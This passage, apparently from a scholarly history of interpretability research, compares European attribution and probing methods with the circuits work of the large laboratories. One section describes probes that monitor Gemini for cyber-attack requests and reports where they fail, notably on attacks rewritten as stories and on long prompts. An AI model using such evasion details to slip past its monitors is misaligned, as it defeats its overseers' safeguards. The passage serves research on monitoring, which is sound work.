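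Sparse-autoencoder features still had a small advantage, which disappeared when the researchers switched to relevance patching. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on held-out sentences, and switching off those neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour. LRP therefore produced the smaller of the two improvements, but the claim that neurons match sparse autoencoders depends on it. Arora and colleagues say they developed the attribution method at the same time as the Berlin group and, for simplicity, adopted that group's name for it.

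Their version freezes attention as well as normalisation. They also prove that the halving rule is necessary for conservation in gated blocks, where the network multiplies two signals computed from the same input. If the signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but gradient times input assigns 12 to each signal, for a total of 24. Without the halving, relevance would double at every gated block.

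For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the circuit is organized much like the agreement circuit in pythia-1b. Neurons in the middle layers respond to the grammatical number of the noun, and neurons in the last layers, at the final position, respond to the number of the coming verb. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. The automatically generated labels are less reliable. For example, one neuron that helps to detect plural subjects has a label about "podem", a Portuguese verb form.

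Arora and colleagues also repeated a study in which Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 by hand, which fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's features. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's first choice of answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital.

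The researchers chose how strongly to change each group and removed 12 neurons from the circuits by hand, so these demonstrations somewhat overstate how well the method works. But they found similar steps in a different model without training a dictionary, which is good evidence that Anthropic's result did not depend on its transcoders. Avoiding that training also makes the work much cheaper for people outside the large laboratories.

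The advantage of relevance patching shrinks when the components are larger. On a benchmark with circuits made of whole attention heads and neuron blocks, its average error was 0.08, the same as that of plain attribution patching, and it was worse on two of the five tasks. Arora and colleagues still call it the best method on that benchmark. The neuron circuits are also hard to read. When connections were included as well as neurons, reaching 80 per cent faithfulness took about 100,000 connections, and the researchers acknowledge that people need better ways to group and label what the method finds.

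Other researchers have started to cite both lines of work. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a South Korean paper on attributing a model's output to its components, cites AttnLRP and relevance patching as well as the Amsterdam work on attention rollout.

### Attribution graphs as a form of relevance propagation

Anthropic's attribution graphs use much of the same mathematics as LRP. Arora and colleagues come close to saying this when they cite Anthropic's paper alongside Ali and colleagues for the idea of replacing a model's non-linear steps with linear ones. They don't compare the two methods in detail, but the formulas allow a direct comparison.

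Attribution graphs and the version of LRP by Ali and colleagues both hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed. The weight of an edge in an attribution graph then equals the contribution that the basic LRP rule would use for the same two units.

LRP and attribution graphs treat the blocks of neurons differently. LRP keeps the original neurons and carries relevance through them, using either the gradient or the rule that passes relevance on unchanged. An attribution graph replaces each block with transcoder features and adds an error node for whatever they miss. LRP therefore needs no error nodes, but its neurons may have several meanings. The graph's features are easier to name, but they belong to a replacement for the model. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues focus on connections, like attribution graphs, but keep the original neurons, like LRP.

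The methods also combine paths differently. LRP sends relevance from a unit *t* back to an earlier unit *s* in proportion to the signed contribution Aₛ→ₜ:

Rₛ = Σₜ (Aₛ→ₜ / Σᵤ Aᵤ→ₜ) × Rₜ

Anthropic's researchers follow the same procedure when they prune a graph, except that they ignore the signs. In LRP's terms, their sharing rule treats evidence for and against the output alike.

If h₁ and h₂ in the small network are treated as features that contribute 3 and 2 to the output, the basic LRP rule gives a₁ all the relevance. Ignoring the signs gives a₁ 47 per cent of the influence and a₂ 53 per cent. The unsigned version is better for pruning, since an input with two strong and opposite effects belongs in the circuit. But it can't show whether the input raised or lowered the output, so a reader has to check the signed edges for that.

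The influence scores in attribution graphs may also share a weakness with some LRP rules. Sixt et al. showed that when all the shares of relevance passed back are positive, relevance gradually loses its connection to the output it started from. The edges that skip layers in an attribution graph should weaken this effect, and researchers could measure what remains by comparing the influence scores for two different answers to the same prompt.

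## Probing in hub laboratories and circuit research in Amsterdam, 2022 to 2026

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on records of Othello games and used probes to test whether the model had formed an internal representation of the board.

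The model, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a word in its vocabulary, and its task was to predict a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that open on square C5, a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

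As in the Amsterdam arithmetic experiments, the researchers knew what the network should be tracking after each symbol. They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate that never fell below 20 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer of the trained network, but about 26 per cent wrong on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

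They then tested whether the model used this representation. They altered its activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. It also worked for boards that legal play cannot produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

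### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board by changing the probe labels from black and white to "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75 per cent with black and white.

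A simple case shows why the labels matter. Suppose one direction in the activations has the value +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, so a linear probe cannot detect black from this direction alone. Recovering the colour requires multiplying this value by a signal for whose turn it is, which a probe with a hidden layer can do but a linear probe cannot. The 75 per cent is roughly what a probe would score if it distinguished empty squares from occupied ones but guessed the colours.

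So the non-linear probe of 2022 had probably done part of the computation itself. Hupkes and colleagues had warned of this risk with complex probes. The comparison with a random network did not reveal the problem, because a random network lacks the signals the probe would need to combine. Nanda and colleagues describe the choice of black and white as an example of researchers projecting their preconceptions onto a model.

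The linear version also simplified the intervention. Li and colleagues had needed several rounds of gradient descent to edit the activations, whereas Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer. This produced 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the older method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which produced 0.02 errors.

They then traced part of the computation, which the Amsterdam arithmetic classifiers could not do. Attention heads in the first layer send information about which moves the players have made to later positions. The vectors these heads write for a played square point roughly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. The probe distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8 per cent accuracy before these heads act and 98.9 per cent afterwards. Some heads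 attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" coding.

The board representation does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the structure of what it represents. Late in the game, however, Othello-GPT often had all the legal moves right at a layer before the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has a simpler route for end games, perhaps because most empty squares are legal moves by then. Editing the board representation still changed the model's predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both routes.

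### The Amsterdam intervention, four years earlier

The 2022 intervention closely resembles the one that Giulianelli and colleagues carried out on subject-verb agreement in 2018. Both groups changed the activations along the gradient of a classifier's error:

x′ = x − α × ∂E/∂x

Here x is the activation, E is the classifier's error and α sets the size of the change. The Amsterdam group had to change the activation at only one word, because an LSTM carries information forward only through its memory. A transformer can also read from earlier positions, which the edit has not changed. When Li and colleagues edited one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer partly restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit at every later layer.

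The Othello experiment is the stronger test. Giulianelli and colleagues pushed the activations towards the correct answer, so they could only improve the model's results on sentences it was getting wrong. Li and colleagues pushed the activations towards a false board and could predict which moves the model should then choose. Li and colleagues also had 1,000 test cases for each type of board, more than twice as many as the Amsterdam group had in total.

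Li and colleagues cite neither Giulianelli and colleagues nor Hupkes and colleagues, but they cite Belinkov's review of probing and say they ran the intervention because he recommended it. His review discusses the Amsterdam experiment, so they may have picked up the idea without knowing its source. Nanda and colleagues cited the 2018 paper a year later, in an appendix on whether models use what probes find.

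Neither Othello paper came from a hub laboratory. Li and colleagues worked at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. Nanda listed himself as independent, and his co-authors were at Michigan and Harvard. But Nanda was already a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, and he later worked on probes at Google DeepMind.

### Linear probes against sparse autoencoders

By 2025 researchers had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders without knowing how well these methods recovered a model's real features. Probing offered a practical test, because if autoencoder features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of those features should need less training data and perform better on unfamiliar text.

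Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five types trained on ordinary activations, mainly from Gemma 2 9B.

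They imagined a researcher who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new examples. Adding autoencoder probes to the researcher's options slightly lowered average performance under normal conditions. An autoencoder probe did best on the validation data in only 14 of the 113 tasks.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoder probes to help more when data was scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong, but they found no meaningful average gain in any of these cases. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in a different language, autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones. The probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight features, one of which responded to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe on the altered text.

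In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they improved the ordinary probes. This gives readers reason to be cautious about earlier successes that relied on weaker comparisons.

In a narrower test, described in a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect whether a user intended harm. Their data included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and instructions that made a harmful-looking text harmless, such as a request to count its words. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and instructions from those in training.

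Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar data. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training examples and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This probe could use everything the autoencoder preserved, but it also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the model has a single concept of harmful intent that the autoencoder missed, or whether the linear probe combines many concepts.

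Autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, that a probe could exploit. The team fixed the data before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probes benefited too. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time.

After these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It planned to work instead on comparing models, on models built to show deception, and on models that reason before answering. Smith and colleagues said the probing results alone would not have justified this change. Other researchers had reported similar failures when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour.

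The two comparisons are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. The comparisons also favour probes, which learn from labelled examples of the property in question, while autoencoders learn features without labels. Autoencoders could therefore still be useful for discovering features that nobody has labelled, which probes cannot do. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that on artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

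### Probes that monitor Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google then deployed as a safeguard in versions of Gemini used by the public.

Probes are attractive because they add little cost. They reuse activations that Gemini has to compute anyway, while checking every request with a second language model might double the expense. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as checking with a language model.

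Long prompts caused the biggest problem. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a million-token prompt contains a ten-token harmful request whose tokens each score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.00001. The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which in this example is 1.

| Method | Long attacks missed (%) | Short attacks missed (%) | Rewritten attacks missed (%) | Harmless security questions flagged (%) |
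|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1 | 13.7 | 47.6 | 11.4 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 10.0 | 43.4 | 10.1 |
| Preferred probe | 3.0 | 8.6 | 42.5 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as checker | 6.1 | 8.6 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

A probe that keeps the highest score has more chances to raise a false alarm on a longer text. One such probe flagged 44 per cent of harmless long prompts, though the preferred probe flagged only 1.2 per cent. The rewritten attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the request inside a story, remain a serious weakness, and the preferred probe missed more than two fifths of them.

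Kramár and colleagues also combined the methods by sending a request to the language model only when the probe was uncertain. The combination passed on about 8 per cent of requests and made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

### Whether the old checks survive

The preferred Gemini probe is far more complex than the linear probes of the Amsterdam experiments. It passes each activation through a small neural network and then uses ten attention heads. For each design, the researchers trained 100 versions and kept the one that did best on validation data. By the standards of Hewitt and Liang, such a probe could learn a great deal by itself, but the main text of the paper reports neither a control task nor a test of whether Gemini uses the information the probe detects. It credits Alain and Bengio with linear probes and cites neither the Amsterdam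 work nor Hewitt and Liang.

This is mostly reasonable, because the purpose has changed. A probe that computes the answer itself is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what a model represents, but it can be useful to someone who wants to catch attacks. The paper also has its own check against shortcuts, a set of harmless questions that security experts wrote or selected because they resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. A probe that merely recognised the topic would fail on them. For a monitor, this check is probably more useful than a control task with random labels.

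Causal tests might still matter. If Gemini does not use the information a probe detects, an attacker may be able to change that information without making the model's answer less useful. Testing the probe on new attacks can reveal this weakness but not explain it.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also returns to the older concerns. It examines probes that monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It points out that a probe can achieve a nearly perfect detection score without having identified malicious content, and cites the general literature on probing controls for the same concern. It also states that its own probes' predictive success is not evidence of a causal state inside the model.

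Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) devote separate sections of their long survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to control tasks and amnesic probing. They also recommend steering as a causal test. A researcher adds a probe's direction to the activations, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Barez and colleagues warn that a successful change shows causal influence but doesn't explain the mechanism, since the added vector may affect several features or work through an unintended route. In their short history of probing, they credit several papers from 2015 to 2018, but none from Amsterdam.

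So researchers know about the old checks but apply them unevenly. The Gemini paper covers only one laboratory, though, and Anthropic has also studied probes as monitors that need little compute.

### Faithful circuits from Amsterdam

While the laboratories were adopting probes, researchers in Amsterdam began studying circuits. Michael Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle of the University of Amsterdam wrote *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) with Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. They wanted to improve edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to the connections between components, and to find a better way to judge the circuits it produces.

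Their method, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients. It averages gradients over several inputs between the corrupted one and the clean one, instead of taking the gradient from one run. In the small network from earlier sections, restoring a₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 3, but attribution patching estimates the effect as 1 with the corrupted run's gradient and 5 with the clean run's. As a₁ rises, h₂ is off for the first half of the way and on for the second, so the gradient is 1 and then 5, and the average equals the true effect of 3.

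Researchers had often judged automatic methods by how closely their circuits matched ones found by hand. Hanna and his co-authors found this unreliable, because a circuit can include nearly all the right components and still fail if a vital one is missing. On the indirect-object task, the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90 per cent of the manual circuit's components was 0 per cent faithful.

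The same test on a task about choosing a larger number gave a circuit that was 51 per cent faithful. On subject-verb agreement, with about 250 connections, the circuit from edge attribution patching overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but its faithfulness was poor, while the other two both had good faithfulness. The paper therefore recommends measuring what a circuit does instead of counting the parts it shares with another circuit.

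This work brought a method from attribution research into circuit discovery more than a year before Berlin researchers published relevance patching. It also continued the Amsterdam probing researchers' inquiry into whether a plausible account of a network's internals matched what the network actually used.

### Reviews, teaching and shared tools

Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, also at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed the field's literature in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). They call for clearer concepts and common standards, and discuss risks, including that a better understanding of models could help people make them more capable. Neither had co-written the diagnostic-classifier papers, so the university's interest in the subject had spread beyond the original group. Kantamneni and colleagues cite the review as one of two surveys of mechanistic interpretability.

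In March 2024, at the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL), Hanna taught a tutorial on interpreting transformers with Jaap Jumelet and Willem Zuidema from Amsterdam and Hosein Mohebbi and Afra Alishahi from Tilburg University. It covered methods that measure how a transformer mixes information between words, a family that includes attention rollout, and causal methods for finding circuits. Zuidema had co-written both the original diagnostic-classifier work and the attention rollout paper, so the tutorial covered both the older Amsterdam research and the circuits programme.

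Hanna next worked on an open-source library for making attribution graphs, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The library let outside researchers apply the method to small open models such as Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it in the Anthropic Fellows programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, the original method's lead authors. Hanna was a doctoral student in Amsterdam at the time, but the library was an Anthropic project, linked to Amsterdam through him rather than through a partnership between the institutions.

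## Why exchange was limited

At least six things could have kept the European lines and the hub laboratories apart: different questions, different kinds of model, the poor reputation of saliency maps, separate institutions, practical costs and geography. Several may have contributed at once, but each would have left different evidence. If geography mattered, for example, American work on the same methods should have fared better than European work. A cause is documented if a participant gave it as a reason or a history of the field traces its effect, and only plausible otherwise, even if it fits the dates well.

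### Explaining a decision or recovering an algorithm

Perhaps the groups wanted to know different things. If so, the European methods should suit people affected by a single decision, such as a patient or a loan applicant, but offer little to someone trying to recover the algorithm a model uses.

Kästner and Crook (2024), two philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, make the fullest argument for this view in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They describe most explainability research as divide and conquer: researchers develop many methods, identify situations in which people need explanations, and match the methods to the situations. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour near one input to show which features mattered there. With a counterfactual explanation, an applicant learns what change to the application would have led to a different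 decision.

Kästner and Crook accept that these methods work for their intended purposes. They object that neither shows how a network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, so neither lets anyone predict what the network will do in an unfamiliar situation. Applying more such methods doesn't help, because each picks up one kind of information and the results remain unconnected.

They illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A heatmap can highlight the label, but it can't show why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to text about it, which makes the mistake predictable.

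This is a convincing argument against relying on heatmaps alone, but it does not establish that the European groups were doing something fundamentally different. Kästner and Crook say that mechanistic interpretability is distinctive in how it coordinates its methods, not in which methods it uses. Its researchers look for components, form hypotheses about their functions, rule out alternatives and revise. The Amsterdam arithmetic study fits this description well, since it set out two algorithms and tested which one the network followed. The Clever Hans study fits it partly, since the Berlin group edited photographs to test what its heatmaps had suggested. Kästner and Crook nevertheless cite that study among the tools that explain narrow aspects of a system. Their own main example, the curve circuit in InceptionV1, also covers only a small part of a network, about 50,000 parameters in five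 early layers.

Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, builds on their argument but draws the boundary less sharply. He lists LRP among the techniques that help researchers divide a network into functional parts, although he doubts that saliency methods alone can give a complete mechanistic explanation. He also points out that people without technical training may still need simpler explanations, which he suggests researchers could provide by describing the same mechanism at a higher level.

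Stein (2026) raises a more serious challenge in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*. He argues that neural networks resist division into parts, and that central examples of the field's work are not mechanistic explanations. If he is right, the contrast with the European methods is much weaker. However, his conference abstract doesn't name the examples. Kästner and Crook had already answered the general objection by saying that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that researchers have to try decomposing a network to find out how far they can.

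*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) divides the research by audience, into explanations for non-specialists and explanations for theorists. Berlin researchers worked on both. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), Przemyslaw Biecek and Wojciech Samek (a co-author of the original LRP paper) distinguish explanations that justify a decision to a user from explanations that help developers question a model, and call for more of the second kind.

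Biecek and Samek also complain that reviewers often ask for user studies, which makes it hard to publish techniques meant only for expert developers. Most of the recent, highly cited explainability reviews they examined focused on users' trust, rights and values. The sample was small and informal, but it suggests that the field around LRP had moved away from the questions circuit researchers ask, even if some of LRP's creators had not.

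European regulation is unlikely to have limited the exchange. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, years after LRP and diagnostic classifiers appeared. Kästner and Crook also use the Act's human oversight requirements to argue for mechanistic interpretability.

### Similar calculations, different claims

People can ask different questions and still use the same methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, by four Harvard researchers, argues for shared techniques by sorting attribution methods according to how they calculate their scores.

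| Technique | Scores for inputs | Scores for training examples | Scores for components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove one item | Cover part of a picture | Retrain without one example | Activation patching |
| Use a gradient | Gradient times input | Compare the gradients of two examples | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Predict outputs from the choice of training data | Predict the effect of removing components |

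In the small network from earlier sections, changing input a₁ from 1 to 0 is the same kind of experiment as changing hidden neuron h₁ from 3 to 2, but the first belongs to explainable AI and the second to mechanistic interpretability.

The paper also suggests new research based on gaps in this scheme. For example, methods based on second derivatives, which measure how a gradient changes, exist for inputs and training examples but not yet for components. Researchers who knew only one of the three areas would be less likely to notice such a gap.

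This argument fits some of the European lines better than others. The paper's main table of methods omits LRP, diagnostic classifiers and B-cos networks. LRP would fit easily, since its basic rule reduces to gradient times input in many networks. The other two fit less well, because a diagnostic classifier measures what information is present rather than how much anything contributed, and B-cos is a way of building networks. The paper acknowledges that its scheme doesn't cover every method and gives sparse autoencoders as an exception.

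Similar calculations can support different claims. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strict definition of mechanistic interpretability, under which an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions and trace a continuous causal chain step by step. LRP heatmaps, probe accuracies and B-cos matrices fail the last condition, but so do lists of sparse-autoencoder features. Anthropic's attribution graphs also leave a gap in the chain wherever they freeze attention. The definition therefore distinguishes ambitious explanations from modest ones more clearly than it distinguishes the hub laboratories' work from European work.

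*Towards Unified Attribution* also considers the view that the areas benefited from developing apart. Each built up its own aims and good practices, and could compare its methods with those of close neighbours, as component attribution could with model pruning. This is a fair reason not to treat every missing citation as a loss. But the techniques overlapped enough for researchers to exchange them, so incompatible methods cannot explain why they so rarely did.

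### Image classifiers and language models

Differences in the type of model studied do not seem to explain the limited exchange, because the groups did not exchange more when they studied the same type. In 2020 Olah and colleagues were studying InceptionV1, an image classifier of the kind the Berlin group had been explaining for five years, but Olah was deliberately distancing his work from heatmaps. When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they moved closer to the Amsterdam group's subject, and complaints of rediscovery followed.

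Saphra and Wiegreffe call the newcomers' failure to engage with the existing field a historical accident. In their account, machine learning researchers around 2020 tended to treat image results as central and language as an application. More than three times as many papers in the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, referred to the vision conference CVPR as to any ACL conference. Someone trained in that environment could easily have moved into language research without knowing its literature.

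The type of model mattered more for LRP, because its rules did not carry over smoothly to transformers. Ali and colleagues fixed the resulting loss of relevance only in 2022, a year after the hub researchers had switched to transformers. B-cos language models did not appear until 2025. But researchers had applied LRP to text as early as 2016, so it was never only a method for images. Diagnostic classifiers did not have this problem, since a linear probe works on a transformer's activations just as it does on an LSTM's.

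### The reputation of saliency maps

The reputation of saliency maps is the best-documented cause of limited exchange with LRP, since Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah has confirmed more than once why he chose the name "mechanistic interpretability". If that reputation was decisive, LRP should have been affected most, diagnostic classifiers should have been unaffected, and hub researchers should have avoided gradient-based scores altogether.

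LRP remained outside circuit research until 2025, but hub researchers returned to gradient-based scores in 2023, when Nanda introduced attribution patching. Although they had rejected heatmaps as explanations of a network, they used gradients to shortlist components for experiments.

Probing also had a damaged reputation. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite studies in which badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. The hub laboratories adopted probes anyway, so a bad reputation is not enough to keep a method out if people have a strong practical reason to use it. For several years, circuit researchers may have had no such reason to use LRP, because the plain gradient was already available and appeared to work.

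The joint critiques by Google Brain and TU Berlin were a form of exchange, but people who joined the field after 2021 may never have followed that debate.

This explanation is harder to apply to B-cos networks. The Saarbrücken group shared the distrust of post-hoc heatmaps, which could have made its work attractive to the hub laboratories. But a B-cos explanation looks like a heatmap, so a reader might have dismissed it as another one. No published statement from a hub researcher supports either account.

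### Forums, fellowships and workshops

If institutions were responsible, we would expect researchers to neglect work from outside their community, whatever its method or country, and to exchange more ideas when they share workplaces and training. Both predictions fit the record fairly well.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers shared most mechanistic interpretability work before mid-2023 on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. They rarely published in academic venues. Some people in the AI safety community opposed publication altogether because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers did not know this community existed, and its members may have taken these researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

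Academic searches also missed much of the work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 publications for 2024, while the same database listed 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They warn that such databases don't list blog and forum posts.

Separate venues explain why academics overlooked the circuits researchers better than they explain the reverse, since the LRP paper appeared in an open-access journal and ACL makes the Amsterdam papers freely available online. Recruitment better explains why hub researchers overlooked these papers. Since 2021 the MATS programme has been a major route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Many came because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them could reduce it. They had no earlier training in language research, and the popular guides they read often started with work from 2021 or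 2022.

Academic NLP researchers had their own venues for interpretability work. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and ACL added an interpretability track in 2020. Circuit researchers mostly preferred general machine learning conferences or new workshops of their own. ACL's former preprint policy also discouraged them from submitting to its conferences.

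In 2023 Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly asked mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to ACL venues, and the workshop invited some of them to join a panel on the divide. On the panel, Nanda conceded that his community was engaging more with academic conferences, but that this growth had not extended to specialised NLP venues. This is strong evidence of the separation because both sides recognised it at the time.

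The evidence that funding limited exchange is weaker. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, had distributed millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and that student societies at elite universities discuss the subject over free meals. They argue that language researchers later adopted the "mechanistic" label because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. This would have brought the communities closer. Philanthropic grants may earlier have allowed circuit researchers to work without the approval of academic reviewers, while public funds may have kept the European groups tied to journals and conferences, but neither effect is documented.

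Two later collaborations fit the institutional explanation, because in both cases someone from a European university entered through one of the hub's own training programs. Rezaei Jafari worked on relevance patching during MATS, and Hanna worked on Anthropic's graph library as a fellow. However, these are only two successes, and there is no comparable record of people who went through the same programs without bringing a method.

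### Costs and access to models

Practical burdens such as computation and retraining could explain why the hub laboratories adopted probes and not B-cos networks, but not why they didn't adopt LRP. Google DeepMind chose probes for Gemini partly because they need almost no computation to run. Using B-cos networks would require a laboratory to retrain or convert a model and perhaps accept lower accuracy, when its competitors do neither. LRP, however, needs only about as much computation as the gradients that circuit researchers were already using.

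No hub laboratory appears to have given lost capability as a reason for not using B-cos, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The laboratories have also changed model designs themselves, Anthropic with the softmax linear unit and OpenAI with weight-sparse transformers. These were research models, in which losing some capability matters much less than in a product, but they show that researchers at the laboratories would consider altering a network to make it easier to understand. The Saarbrücken results could have interested them for that reason.

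The resources required also kept academics away from circuit research. Kästner and Crook say that mechanistic interpretability takes much more technical knowledge, money and time than applying existing explanation methods, and may only be worthwhile where the stakes are high. They answer the objection that researchers will never keep up with new models by arguing that findings may transfer from one model to another. They add that a requirement that takes time to meet could even be useful if it gave political institutions time to react.

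They are also optimistic because researchers studying a neural network, unlike those studying a brain, can know its weights and training data and run any experiment they like. Only people with full access to the model can do this. An outside researcher cannot read the activations of Claude or Gemini, so cannot apply LRP, train a probe or patch a component. European academics lacked this access to the models that mattered most to the hub laboratories, and those laboratories may have seen results on smaller models as less relevant.

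Restricted access was only a partial barrier, though. Kevin Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which anyone could download, and much of the later circuit research used open models such as Pythia, Llama and Gemma. Researchers inside the laboratories could also read the European papers. Access to models therefore helps explain who could do which experiments, but explains little about who cited whom.

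### Geography

Distance itself does not explain the neglect that Amsterdam experienced, because researchers both near and far from the hub laboratories were neglected too. Belinkov, whose complaint was among the most detailed, works at the Technion in Israel. Saphra is at Harvard, and Wiegreffe is at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Through an oversight, "Causal Scrubbing" did not cite work on causal abstraction by Geiger, Icard and Potts, who were at Stanford, in the San Francisco Bay Area.

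Geographic distance is also hard to reconcile with the hub's inclusion of London, which is much closer to Amsterdam, Berlin and Saarbrücken than to San Francisco. Rabiza names Conjecture, a London company, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that took up mechanistic research. Since London joined the community despite its distance from San Francisco, distance is unlikely to have kept Amsterdam out.

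Some people in continental Europe also joined the discussion fairly early. Saphra and Wiegreffe count a 2023 paper led by Hanna as mechanistic interpretability, and Kästner and Crook, working in Bayreuth, defended the approach in a 2023 preprint of their article. Both papers appeared three years after "Zoom In", so they don't show that continental Europeans were involved from the start. But they predate the main collaborations between the institutions, and the researchers did not have to move to California to write them.

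Geography may still have had an indirect effect. Someone who lives near a laboratory can more easily attend an informal workshop, meet a mentor or take a job there. But a researcher in Jerusalem or Seattle would have faced a similar disadvantage, so any such effect came from being far from a few places rather than from being European. Isolating a European effect would require comparing citations to European and American papers of the same age, on the same method and from the same type of venue, which the existing citation studies did not do. Unless such a comparison shows otherwise, distance explains little beyond what recruitment and venues already explain.

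### A separate history for each tradition

The documented reason for the limited exchange with Amsterdam is that a new community arrived with its own training and reading lists and did not engage with existing language research. A difference in research questions is a poor explanation, because the arithmetic experiments and the circuits programme were both meant to identify algorithms. The reputation of heatmaps does not explain it either, because it is irrelevant to probes. The same history accounts for the neglect of American and Israeli work, which is a good reason to prefer it to any explanation specific to Amsterdam.

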